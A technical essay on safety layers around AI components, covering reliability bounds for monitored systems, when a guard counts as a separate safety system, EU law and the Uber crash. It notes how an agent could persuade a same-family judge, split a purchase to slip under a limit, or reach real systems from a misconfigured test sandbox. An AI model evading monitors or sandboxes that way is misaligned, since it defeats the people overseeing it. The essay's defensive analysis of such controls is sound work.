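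After the hardware failures in the fault tree, the target leaves 8 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for everything else. The AI component could then give a dangerous command at most once in 125 hours. A learned filter between the planner and the layer could bring the rate down to this limit by catching 92% of the planner's dangerous commands. The developers would not need to show that the filter fails independently of the planner, as long as they measured the 92% on the planner's own dangerous commands. Bloomfield and Rushby recommend this kind of arrangement, with a learned guard that reduces the demands on a simple, conventionally engineered backup.

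The bound is an average over what assessors believe, not over the robots in a fleet. If 1,000 robots share one design, a p_B of 10⁻⁴ means a one in 10,000 chance that all of them have a faulty layer, so an operator can't expect good robots to compensate for bad ones.

### What "perfect" assumes about the specification

Littlewood and Rushby call a channel perfect if it never fails critically, however long it operates. They judge failure against the correct safety property, even if the written specification gets it wrong. A formal proof shows only that a program matches its written specification, so assessors who have such a proof must still allow for the chance that the specification is wrong.

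The claim of perfection also covers only the layer's decision rule. The rule "brake if the scanner reports an object inside the braking distance" is simple enough that its program might be perfect. Whether the scanner reports every person, however, varies from one demand to the next, and Littlewood and Rushby say that reliability, not perfection, is the right notion for such a property. Even careful verification of the rule therefore does not remove the covariance that glare and kneeling workers introduce between the layer's failures and the AI component's.

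The choice of property can matter more than the quality of the program. In February 2005, two engines of an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London stopped because the tanks feeding them were empty, although other tanks held plenty of fuel. The computer that controlled fuel transfer had issued the right commands but could not transmit them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the warning computer ignored its alarm unless both fuel computers had failed. Littlewood and Rushby think the designers probably did this to avoid false alarms. The monitor measured the fuel level independently, but its alarm depended on the status of the system it was supposed to check.

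Littlewood and Rushby would have monitored how the fuel was distributed among the tanks, which would have revealed the problem much earlier in the flight. They recommend taking the properties to monitor from the safety case, because the mistake is often in the requirements for individual components.

### Monitors that act when they should not

The product p_A × p_B covers only failures to act. Littlewood and Rushby treat needless actions separately:

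rate of needless actions ≤ r × q + M₂

Here q is the probability that the monitor is imperfect in this respect, r is how often such a monitor would act needlessly, and M₂ covers shared mechanisms. As with the robot's needless stops, the AI component's failure rate does not enter the calculation. If a needless action is dangerous, Littlewood and Rushby suggest that q may have to be as low as 10⁻⁶. Thorough testing of the monitor could show that r is small, which would relax the requirement on q to about 10⁻³.

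This argument does not apply to the robot's layer. In the earlier example, the layer stops the robot needlessly once every 20 hours, so we know it is imperfect and q is 1. Its builders have to make needless stops less frequent or less dangerous, for instance by keeping forklifts out of the robots' aisles.

A needless action may also come at the worst time. In May 1997, the pilots of an American Airlines Airbus A300 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main displays went blank. A monitor had received data showing that the aircraft was rolling at more than 40 degrees a second. The data were correct, but the monitor's designers had considered that rate physically implausible, so the monitor treated it as evidence of a failed data connection and triggered a reset. The monitor worked as specified, but the same emergency that caused it to act was when the pilots most needed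 their displays.

### Dependence between an assessor's doubts

So far, we have treated p_A and p_B as known. Assessors have to estimate both, and evidence of faults in one channel may make them doubt the other. If the planner fails in an unexpected way during testing, they may wonder whether the team also misunderstood the layer's requirements.

Suppose an assessor thinks a project team is equally likely to be good or poor. A good team would achieve a p_A of 10⁻⁴ and a p_B of 10⁻³, while a poor team would achieve 10⁻² and 10⁻¹. Multiplying the average p_A by the average p_B gives 2.6 × 10⁻⁴. But the two values are high or low together, so the average of their products is 5.0 × 10⁻⁴, almost twice as high.

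Littlewood and Rushby set aside a probability C for faults that would defeat both channels and treat the remaining doubts as independent, which gives a bound of roughly C + p_A × p_B. With a C of 10⁻⁵, a p_A of 10⁻³ and a p_B of 10⁻², the total is 2 × 10⁻⁵. If better engineering reduced both probabilities to 10⁻⁴, their product would fall to 10⁻⁸, but the total would stay just above 10⁻⁵. British nuclear guidance recommends that assessors claim no less than 10⁻⁵ for common-cause faults, so C limits what they can claim for the pair.

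Littlewood and Rushby think C is unnecessary for monitors, because a monitor that checks a safety property differs so much from the system it supervises. That seems optimistic for the robot, because its planner and layer may well take their requirements from the same hazard analysis.

Littlewood and Povyakalo (2013), in *Conservative reasoning about epistemic uncertainty for the probability of failure on demand*, avoid asking assessors how their doubts are related. Littlewood and Rushby summarise the result as "multiply the claims and add the doubts". If an assessor is 95% confident that p_A is below 10⁻⁴ and 90% confident that p_B is below 10⁻⁴, the doubts are 5% and 10%, so the assessor can be at least 85% confident that the pair's PFD is below 10⁻⁸, however the doubts are related. But the other 15% is unaccounted for, and the PFD could be far worse there.

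*Conservative bounds for the pfd of a 1-out-of-2 software-based system* (2013), by the same two researchers, covers channels that are too complex to be perfect. The assessor states a probability that the pair performs no worse than independent channels would. As a rough example, suppose that two channels each fail on 0.6% of demands and the assessor is 90% sure that they meet this condition. In the other 10% of cases, both might fail on the same 0.6% of demands. The average probability that both fail on a demand is then about 6 × 10⁻⁴, some 18 times the figure for independent channels.

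### Channels that are nearly perfect

Testing cannot easily establish that a layer is perfect. A layer that has passed a million tests may still have a fault that appears once in ten million demands. If an assessor starts with the most pessimistic beliefs, even an infinite number of successful tests would not raise their confidence that the layer is perfect.

Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017), in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand (pfd) of a 1-out-of-2 system*, therefore replace perfection with quasi-perfection. A quasi-perfect channel has a PFD below some small number ε, chosen so that it will probably never fail during the system's life. In their example, a reactor protection system faces two demands a year for 50 years. An ε of 10⁻⁴ gives a 99% chance that it handles all 100 demands. If p_B is now the probability that B is not quasi-perfect, the bound is

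P(both fail) ≤ ε × (1 − p_B) + p_A × p_B

The first term does not include p_A, because B's rare failures might all occur on demands where A also fails. With the reactor's ε of 10⁻⁴, a p_A of 10⁻³ and a p_B of 10⁻², the bound is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴, nearly all of it from ε. Claiming quasi-perfection therefore helps only if ε is small compared with the target for the pair. Zhao and colleagues show that for some values, their bound responds better to test evidence and is less pessimistic than the bound for perfect channels.

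The robot's layer would need a much smaller ε than the reactor's. One robot produces about 8,760 demands in ten years, so a 99% chance of no miss requires an ε of about 10⁻⁶. A fleet of 1,000 robots requires about 10⁻⁹, and showing this by testing alone would take about 2.6 billion demands without a miss.

### Causes that an AI component and its layer share

The product p_A × p_B covers only one source of dependence, hard demands, and only for a layer that might be perfect. It does not cover the other causes of failure that AI components and their layers can share.

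| Shared cause | Example | What the bound requires |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor | Dirt covers a lidar that both use | A separate term, M |
| Processor | The processor freezes and stops both programs | A separate term, M |
| Specification gap | The hazard analysis omits kneeling workers | A separate term, C |
| Update | One faulty release changes both the planner and the layer's limits | A separate term, and new evidence that the layer is perfect |
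| Training data | Neither network has seen a yellow vest | The bound does not apply |
| Model family | An agent and its judge, built on the same language model, misread a request in the same way | The bound does not apply |

The separate terms can easily be larger than the product. If a dirty lidar caused just 1% of the robot's dangerous commands and also blinded the layer, there would be 10⁻³ hazardous events an hour, a thousand times the target. Giving the layer its own lidar would prevent most of these events, although dust in the warehouse could still cover both lidars.

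Updates are less of a problem if they change only the AI component, since retraining the planner changes f_A but not p_B. Developers lose this advantage if they release both programs together.

The bound doesn't apply when the layer and the AI component share training data or a model family, because everyone expects a learned layer to have a miss fraction above zero. Its developers cannot claim that it might be perfect, so they have two unreliable channels whose failures have an unknown covariance. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that combining several perception systems usually works better than using one, but they warn that some scenes are so strange that every system may misread them, and that developers keep finding such scenes as they collect more.

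Using different sensors does not remove the dependence if their data pass through a shared stage. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The car had cameras, radar and lidar, and first detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software that combined the sensor data kept changing her classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object, so it never predicted her path correctly. A layer that checked the car's planned path against this software's output would have had the same problem.

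The practical way to account for shared failures in a learned layer is to measure its miss fraction on the AI component's own failures, as Anthropic did for its coding agent's filter. The resulting 17% includes any tendency of the filter to make the same mistakes as the agent. Testing on artificial attacks or another company's agent would not capture that tendency, even with a much larger sample.

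### A monitor that uses the AI component's outputs

Designers usually prevent dependence by requiring that a monitor not rely on what it monitors, a rule also reflected in the separation requirements of safety standards. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, May 2026) argues that a monitor can sometimes break this rule and keep its guarantee.

Later work builds on Perception Simplex, a design in which a conventional lidar program checks a self-driving car's learned obstacle detection. At distance x, the program always detects an obstacle whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. From this, engineers can calculate a speed at which the car can always stop in time. But the program has no lane information, so it may trigger an emergency stop for an obstacle in the next lane.

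In Synergistic Simplex, the monitor takes the lane boundaries from the learned system. It brakes for an obstacle in the car's own lane, releases the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignores anything farther away. Whether the monitor may use a particular output depends on how that output is connected to the obstacle detection it checks:

- It may not use anything that feeds into obstacle detection, such as a shared image-processing step, because one fault could then mislead both.
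- It may not use anything that obstacle detection feeds into, such as the planned route, because this would create a loop that the proof does not cover.
- It may use an output with no path to or from obstacle detection, such as lane detection.

Bansal and colleagues prove that if lane detection is correct and only the learned obstacle detection fails, the fault cannot make the car drive unsafely. The older design gives the same guarantee, but the two designs differ if lane detection also fails. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane fault alone leads to unsafe driving, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does so when no monitor intervenes, and f₃ the probability that a lane fault misleads the monitor. The last column uses invented values of 10%, 90% and 50% for these probabilities.

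| Arrangement | Probability of unsafe driving if both fail | Example |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 91% |
| Monitor that uses lane detection | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 50.5% |
| Separate monitor | f₁ | 10% |

With these values, the extra risk is five times the risk with a separate monitor. Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal and point out that neither design guarantees safety in this case, but it is marginal only if lane faults rarely mislead the monitor or the two faults rarely occur together.

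They tested the designs in a driving simulator, with ten runs for each combination of design and obstacle position. To imitate a missed obstacle, they recorded the learned system's commands on an empty road and replayed them with an obstacle present.

| Design | Obstacle in the car's lane: runs with a collision | Obstacle in the next lane: routes completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 100% | 100% |
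| Separate monitor | 0% | 10% |
| Monitor that uses lane detection | 0% | 70% |

The lane information made the car much more useful, and no design hit the obstacle in the next lane. Ten runs are too few to establish much about safety, since even a true collision rate of 26% would produce no collisions in ten runs about 5% of the time. In a separate test with a different simulator, the monitor gave the planner the missed obstacle's location and let it try again before braking. The car then completed 29 of 39 routes, or 74%.

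The weak point is how Bansal and colleagues define independence. They count two functions as independent if neither feeds into the other, even when both use the same sensors. In their experiment, lane detection and obstacle detection shared sensors and came from a single learned driving model. Low sun could therefore disrupt both at once, just as glare defeats both channels in the earlier example. The guarantee would still be true, but it would not apply when it matters most. The experiment provides no evidence about such joint failures, because Bansal and colleagues assumed correct lane detection, working sensors and stationary obstacles.

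Bansal and colleagues reply that a car needs correct lane detection anyway, just as it needs working brakes. But steering and monitoring may need different accuracy. If the detected lane boundary is briefly half a metre off, the steering may hardly change, yet the monitor could place a stopped car in the wrong lane. Once the monitor relies on lane detection to decide whether to brake, lane detection is part of the safety function and has to meet that function's integrity level.

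The same would happen if the warehouse robot's layer used the planner's map to ignore people behind a fence. The robot would make fewer needless stops, but a wrong map could cause it to hit someone, so the builders would need evidence that the map meets SIL 2. They could avoid this by giving the layer its own fixed map of the fences, which would rarely need updating because fences seldom move. A car has more to gain from the learned system's help because lanes change at every junction. Its designers could also require evidence that the monitor can check independently, such as the signed laser readings Jackson and colleagues proposed.

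## Deciding whether a given layer is a separate safety system

As the example of the planner's map suggests, the boundary of a safety system depends on what the layer needs to work and who relies on it, regardless of where the design drawings place each part. Engineers can use five tests to find that boundary.

| Test | What the builders have to show | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard | The layer performs a safety function that they have traced to a named hazard | Standard: IEC 61508 assigns integrity levels to safety functions |
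| Credit | The safety argument needs the layer to reach the tolerable risk | Partly standard: IEC 61511 limits the credit for a protection developed outside its rules |
| Worst output | The layer keeps working whatever the AI component does | Standard for the separation (clause 7.5.2.4 of IEC 61508-1), synthesis for the wording |
| Authority | Nothing can carry out a command that the layer has refused | Synthesis |
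| Change | Engineers can specify, change and test the layer without touching the AI component | Synthesis |

The tests marked as synthesis combine practices from several industries, and no standard lists all five together.

The hazard and credit tests determine whether anything needs an integrity level. The worst-output, authority and change tests determine whether the layer can meet that level by itself. A layer that passes all five is a separate safety system. If the safety argument depends on the layer but the layer fails any of the last three tests, it belongs to a larger safety-related system, and the AI component inside that system needs the level too. If the argument doesn't depend on the layer, the builders can keep it as extra protection without a level.

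Builders might try to avoid the work by leaving the layer out of the safety argument. They can check whether this is justified by deleting the layer from the fault tree and recalculating the hazard rate. Without its layer, the warehouse robot would drive toward a person about once every 10 hours, so its safety argument depends on the layer even if the argument doesn't mention it.

Besides a wrong command, the AI component's worst output may be a malformed value, a flood of requests or no output at all. A language-model agent may also write text that causes the layer to allow a call it should block. The test does not cover outside causes, such as glare, that disable both the AI component and the layer. Those need the separate analysis of shared causes.

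A layer that makes the right decision still lacks authority if a later program can change its command, so the layer has to act last. Suppose it reduces a robot's commanded speed from 2 m/s to 0.5 m/s, and a later program smooths the motion by averaging the old and new commands. The robot then drives at 1.25 m/s. For software agents, *From Governance Norms to Enforceable Controls* (Koch, 2026) places the layer where the system dispatches tool calls, because a program can still inspect an action there before it has any outside effect.

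### Three layers on the robot

A speed clamp inside the planner is a line of code that reduces any command above the limit. It addresses a real hazard but fails when the planner's output is worst. In most programming languages, dividing zero by zero in floating-point arithmetic either stops the program or produces "not a number" (NaN). The test "is this greater than 1.0?" is false for NaN, so the clamp would pass it to the motor controller. If the planner freezes, the clamp freezes with it, and the last command may remain in force. The clamp also changes with every release of the planner.

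The clamp is part of the controller and gets no separate credit. The builders should still keep it, because it reduces the number of dangerous commands that reach the separate safety layer. They could make the limit separate by moving it into a motor drive with its own processor and speed sensor.

A monitor on the planner's own processor is harder to judge, because the result depends on how well the builders keep the two programs apart. Odinokov and Yavorskiy (2026), in *Ensuring Safe Physical AI in Urban Mobility via Hazard-Informed Synthesized Envelopes*, describe a design for delivery robots and self-driving cars with three mechanisms:

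- Projection checks each command against a safe region and changes or rejects it if necessary.
- Isolation reserves computing resources for essential functions, so that a busy neural network can't delay them.
- Transfer is a Simplex switch that acts when the estimated safety margin becomes too small.

Isolation addresses the late check that made the robot hit a person in the earlier example. But Odinokov and Yavorskiy estimate the safety margin with a model trained on simulated hazards, so a learned component determines when the fallback takes over. Reserving processor time for that model does not correct its errors. They are still building a proof of concept, so there are no results on how often the model would be wrong.

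The shared-processor monitor can count as a separate safety system only after its builders have shown that the partitions hold, that a watchdog on another circuit responds if the processor freezes, and that the monitor has its own sensor. Until then, it is part of the control system. If the monitor also uses a learned margin, the builders need to support the model behind it with the evidence required of a learned safety function.

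A safety-rated scanner with its own stop circuit is the clearest case. It detects people with its own laser and cuts drive power without using the planner's computer. Its manufacturer can specify, test and certify it before anyone trains the planner. The scanner passes all five tests, so it is a separate safety system and has to meet SIL 2.

Installers can still undo the separation by making the scanner depend on data from the planner. Suppose the scanner monitors a short zone at low speed and a longer one at high speed, and gets the robot's speed from the planner. If the planner wrongly reports 1 m/s when the robot is moving at 2 m/s, the scanner monitors only the 0.35 m needed to stop from the lower speed. The robot then hits a person at about 1.8 m/s. The scanner needs its own measurement of speed, for example from sensors on the wheels.

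A layer can pass the tests for separateness and still be ineffective. A scanner mounted too high to detect a kneeling worker is just as separate as one at the right height.

### Three layers around a software agent

Koch gives the example of a rule engine that supervises an agent buying supplies for a company. One rule allows orders only from approved vendors, and another requires a person to approve any purchase above €5,000. Koch recommends enforcing a rule at runtime only if a program can observe the relevant facts beforehand, the rule is precise, people can tolerate the interruption, and a later review would come too late. Both rules meet these conditions, but a requirement to rank suppliers fairly does not, because a program can't determine what is fair in a quick check before each action.

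The verdict therefore applies to one hazard at a time. The engine can be a separate safety system against payments to unapproved vendors while providing no protection against unfair rankings. To pass on worst output, the engine must keep a running total across calls, because an agent could split a €12,000 purchase into three orders of €4,000, each below the limit. To pass on authority, the gateway must hold the passwords for the purchasing system and the agent must have none. The agent must also be unable to change the list of approved vendors, because the engine depends on that list just as the calendar agent's rules depended on correct privacy labels.

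Rule engines have more time to check an action than robot layers do, because a purchase order can usually wait a few seconds while a moving robot can't. They may therefore suit a method described by Könighofer and colleagues, which works out which actions are safe while the agent is running, with no guaranteed limit on how long the calculation takes. Könighofer and colleagues consider the method suitable where the agent can wait without causing harm.

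A language-model judge from the same model family as the agent fails the worst-output test because it reads what the agent writes, so a persuasive justification for a harmful call can mislead it. A numeric limit check doesn't have this weakness, since wording can't change whether 6,000 is greater than 5,000. The judge also fails the change test if the supplier updates both models together. Using a judge from another family removes some shared causes of failure, but an agent could still persuade it.

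The judge is therefore extra protection and should get no credit as a separate system. If the builders can't reach the tolerable risk without it, they have to treat it as a learned safety function and produce the evidence required for one. The evidence so far would not support much credit. Koch cites ToolSafe, a study in which guardrails that checked each step reduced harmful tool calls under attack by 65% on average, which corresponds to a risk reduction factor of about 2.9. This is far below the factor of more than 10 that SIL 1 requires, although newer models may do better and attacks in a test differ from everyday demands.

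The last case is a network filter around a test environment. Developers test an agent's dangerous abilities in a closed imitation of a computer network, and the filter blocks traffic to the outside. Every attempted outside connection during the test is a demand on the filter, even though Koch lists sandbox design among the decisions that engineers make before operation. If the filter lets a connection through, the agent is acting on real systems.

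The filter clearly passes the hazard and credit tests, because nobody should run such an experiment without it. It passes the worst-output and authority tests if it runs on equipment the agent can't control and all traffic has to go through it. It is likely to be weakest on the change test. If the people who prepare each experiment also edit the filter's settings, one mistake can open the environment, and they may not notice because the experiment still runs normally. The filter should therefore be a separate safety system, but it only becomes one when somebody else controls and tests its settings.

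| Layer | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Speed clamp inside the planner | Part of the controller | A planner fault can disable or bypass it |
| Monitor on the planner's processor | Part of the control system until shown separate | It depends on partitions, a watchdog and its own sensor |
| Safety-rated scanner with its own stop circuit | Separate safety system | It needs nothing from the planner |
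| Rule engine on tool calls | Separate for hazards that precise rules cover | The agent can't argue with it or go around it |
| Judge from the same model family | Extra protection without credit | The agent's text can mislead it |
| Network filter around a test environment | Should be separate | The experiment is unsafe without it |

### How the EU AI Act defines a safety component

European lawmakers have drawn the boundary twice, in different places. The EU AI Act places strict duties on high-risk AI systems. An AI safety component of a regulated product is high-risk if the product also needs a conformity assessment by an outside body. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), usually called the Digital Omnibus on AI, changed the definition in July 2026. A component now qualifies if it meets either of two conditions:

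- It fulfils a safety function, which means that its intended purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property.
- Its failure or malfunction endangers people's health and safety or property.

The recitals, which explain the law's aims, add that the provider determines the intended purpose. A neural network that detects people for the robot's layer meets the first condition. The planner's purpose is to move shelves, but it can meet the second. The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), which reproduces the official text, includes a new exclusion for AI used only for non-safety aspects of convenience, automation or optimisation. The next paragraph of the law says the exclusion doesn't apply to systems whose failure would endanger health and safety, so the planner's provider can't avoid the second condition by describing it as mere automation.

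This differs from the engineering view that only the layer needs a safety integrity level. The definition does not mention other protections, so it is also unclear whether the planner's failure counts as endangering anyone if a separate SIL 2 scanner would stop the robot. A conventional scanner does not raise this question because it contains no AI.

### How the Machinery Regulation defines one

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), known as the Machinery Regulation, has a narrower definition. A safety component may be hardware or software, but it must meet all of these conditions:

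- Its maker designed or intended it to fulfil a safety function.
- Somebody places it on the market independently.
- Its failure endangers people.
- The machine can work without it, or with an ordinary component in its place.

The planner can't qualify as a safety component, because the robot doesn't work without it. A layer, such as a neural network, that the robot's manufacturer develops and builds in doesn't qualify either, because nobody sells it separately. The same layer would qualify if the manufacturer bought it from a supplier.

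A learned layer that ensures a safety function can need an outside assessment whether it is sold separately or built into a machine. The six categories that need one in the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* include safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and ensure safety functions. Parltrack, a site that follows EU legislation, also lists machinery with such systems embedded in it. The main difference is that a separate product needs its own documents. According to Mondaq's *New Machinery Regulation* (2023), safety software sold independently must have an EU declaration of conformity, instructions for use and the CE marking.

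It is unclear exactly which systems are self-evolving because, as the testing company Intertek (2025) points out, the regulation has no technical definition of the term. It could cover only systems that keep learning after delivery, or also those whose parameters changed during training and then stayed fixed. Most deployed systems, including the robot's people detector, no longer change after training, so this gap affects a large part of the market.

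| Part of the robot | AI Act | Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional scanner from a supplier | Outside the Act | Safety component |
| Learned people detector from a supplier | Safety component | Safety component, with an outside assessment if it is self-evolving |
| The same detector, developed and built in by the robot's manufacturer | Safety component | Part of the machine, with an outside assessment if it is self-evolving |
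| Planner | Safety component if its failure endangers people | Not a safety component |

A layer's legal label can therefore differ from its results on the five tests. For example, a scanner that gets its speed from the planner is legally a safety component if a supplier sells it separately, even though it fails the worst-output test.

Many of the Machinery Regulation's requirements apply however the layer is labelled. Stop controls must have priority over start controls, and nothing may prevent the machine from stopping after a stop command, which supports the authority test. Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could lead to a hazardous situation, even while the machine is learning, which partly supports the change test. Protective devices must not create additional hazards or be easy to bypass. Self-evolving machines must also stay within their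 defined task and movement space, and their safety software must allow its decisions to be recorded and the records kept for one year.

The two laws apply in stages. The date for the Machinery Regulation comes from CECheck's *Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230*.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 27 July 2026 | The amended AI Act definition is in force |
| 20 January 2027 | The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive |
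| 2 December 2027 | AI Act duties for high-risk uses listed in its Annex III |
| 2 August 2028 | AI Act duties for high-risk AI in regulated products |

According to Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation narrowing the scope of the safety component*, the new exclusion for convenience and optimisation also applies from 2 August 2028.

Machine builders will mostly follow the Machinery Regulation. The 2026 amendment moved machinery into a group of products to which few provisions of the AI Act apply directly. Instead, the European Commission must add matching requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* concludes that, in principle, a manufacturer won't need a separate conformity assessment under the AI Act.

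The Machinery Regulation does not cover a filter on an office agent's tool calls, since no machine is involved. Such a filter could meet the AI Act's definition, but the strict duties apply only if the agent is part of a regulated product or is used for a listed high-risk purpose. The engineering tests are therefore often the only guide for software agents.

### A separate layer that Uber switched off

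The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in March 2018 had a separate protective layer. It was a Volvo with factory-fitted forward collision warning and automatic emergency braking, but Uber disabled both whenever its own system was driving. The US National Transportation Safety Board describes the consequences in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

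Uber had also designed its own system not to brake hard when it could no longer avoid a collision, and relied on the operator to intervene. The operator was looking down toward her phone until about one second before the impact. She began to steer 0.02 seconds before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 mph.

Uber had reasons for disabling Volvo's functions. Its officials said they could not build their system on top of Volvo's braking at the time, according to Streetsblog California's *Uber's Software Flaws Led to Fatal Crash* (2019). IEEE Spectrum's *NTSB Investigation Into Deadly Uber Self-Driving Car Crash Reveals Lax Attitude* adds that Volvo's radars could have interfered with Uber's sensors. Uber also kept emergency braking off while the car was under computer control to reduce the risk of erratic behaviour, as Fox Business' *Uber Arizona fatality* reports. These are real drawbacks of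 adding a layer to a system that somebody else designed. But Uber did not fully replace the capabilities it had removed, and the NTSB found that this took away a layer of redundancy and increased the risk. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's functions available during automated driving, so the problems could be solved.

A company other than Uber had developed Volvo's braking system for a named hazard, so the system passed the hazard and change tests, but Uber had removed its authority to brake. Deleting the system from a fault tree would have shown how much then depended on one person. The NTSB lists inadequate risk assessment among the factors that contributed to the crash.

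The operator was not an independent layer of protection either. The NTSB describes the operator's distraction as a typical effect of automation complacency, in which people pay less attention to a system that usually works. An AI component that drives well for hours can therefore make its human supervisor a less reliable safeguard.

The two protections differed in how much time they had to act. At 45 mph, the car covered about 20 metres a second. Assuming full braking slowed it by 7 m/s every second, it needed about 29 metres to stop. The car was more than 100 metres from the pedestrian when Uber's system first detected her, but less than 20 metres away when the operator looked up, which was too late to stop before reaching the pedestrian. This does not prove that Volvo's braking would have acted early enough, and the NTSB gives the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause.

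### A barrier treated as set-up

In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed that its models had reached real organisations' systems from misconfigured test environments. A developer who treats the barrier around such an environment as a safety system would name the hazard, make one person responsible for the settings, and require a second person to approve any change. Before each experiment, someone would try to reach an outside address that the developer owns, and the experiment would start only if the attempt failed. The barrier would also block all traffic whenever it lost its settings. These measures cost little compared with the experiment, but teams are unlikely to take them if they regard the barrier as ordinary configuration.

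Koch asks for a named owner and a record of evidence for every control, wherever engineers place it. This advice is particularly useful for a network filter, because the people who run the experiment and those who run the network can easily both fail to take responsibility for it.

### Separation that makes a system less safe

Cautious builders may respond by making every protection separate. For the robot, they could add a second layer with its own scanner, logic and brakes. If the new layer makes needless stops as often as the existing one, but at different times, those stops add another 5 × 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour, based on the earlier forklift estimate.

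If the existing layer meets its target, missed cases and hardware failures leave just under 10⁻⁶ hazardous events per hour. Even a second layer that caught all of these would add at least five times as many hazardous events as it prevented. But if the existing layer misses 1% of dangerous commands, it leaves 10⁻³ events per hour, and a second layer could prevent nearly all of them.

The builders could instead stop the robot only when both layers detect a person. This would remove most of the needless stops, but a failure in either layer would disable the protection. With identical hardware, the rate of dangerous hardware failures would double from 2 × 10⁻⁷ to 4 × 10⁻⁷ per hour, and the robot would also fail to stop for anyone either scanner missed.

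Engineers also have to connect each separate layer to the rest of the system and check how it interacts with every other controller. The number of pairs that could give conflicting commands grows from three with three controllers to ten with five. Uber's concern about radar interference was about this kind of interaction.

Needless blocks are also a problem for software agents. If five separate filters each block 0.4% of harmless calls, the rate measured for Anthropic's coding agent, and each blocks different calls, together they block about 2%. An agent making a call every ten seconds would be stopped needlessly about seven times an hour. Koch warns that people bypass safety measures that make a system unusable, and a user who switches off all five filters also loses the one the safety argument depends on.
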